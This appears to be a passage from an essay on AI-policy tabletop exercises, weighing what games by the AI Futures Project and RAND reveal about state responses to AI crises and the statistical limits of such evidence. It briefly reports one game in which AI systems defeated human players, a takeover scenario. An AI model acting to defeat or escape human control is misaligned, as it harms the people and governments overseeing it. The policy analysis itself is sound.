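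In one tabletop exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the players representing China were competent and considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, but the AI systems still won easily. Humans had won in another version, in which a highly alarmed and competent American government led an international pause. One participant's account of two games is weak evidence, but the difference in outcomes is consistent with the view that resolve is of limited use to a state that lacks the means to stop the leading project.

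Because players discuss a crisis before making recommendations, a session with 13 people doesn't produce 13 independent decisions. If six groups faced the same crisis and none chose to attack, the true rate of attack among similar groups could plausibly be as high as 39%. RAND's 52 sessions can't simply be combined to narrow this range, since they used different crises. None of the players risked losing a city, a war or an election, which may have made them bolder than real officials. A real leader might also reject her committee's advice.

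Exercises are more useful for learning what officials would need to know. The players in Two Moonshots wanted a quick way to judge whether an AI breakthrough was real and whether it would give its owner a lasting lead. A government can start building that capability before a crisis, and its officials can use an exercise to test whether the reports they expect to receive would change their decision.
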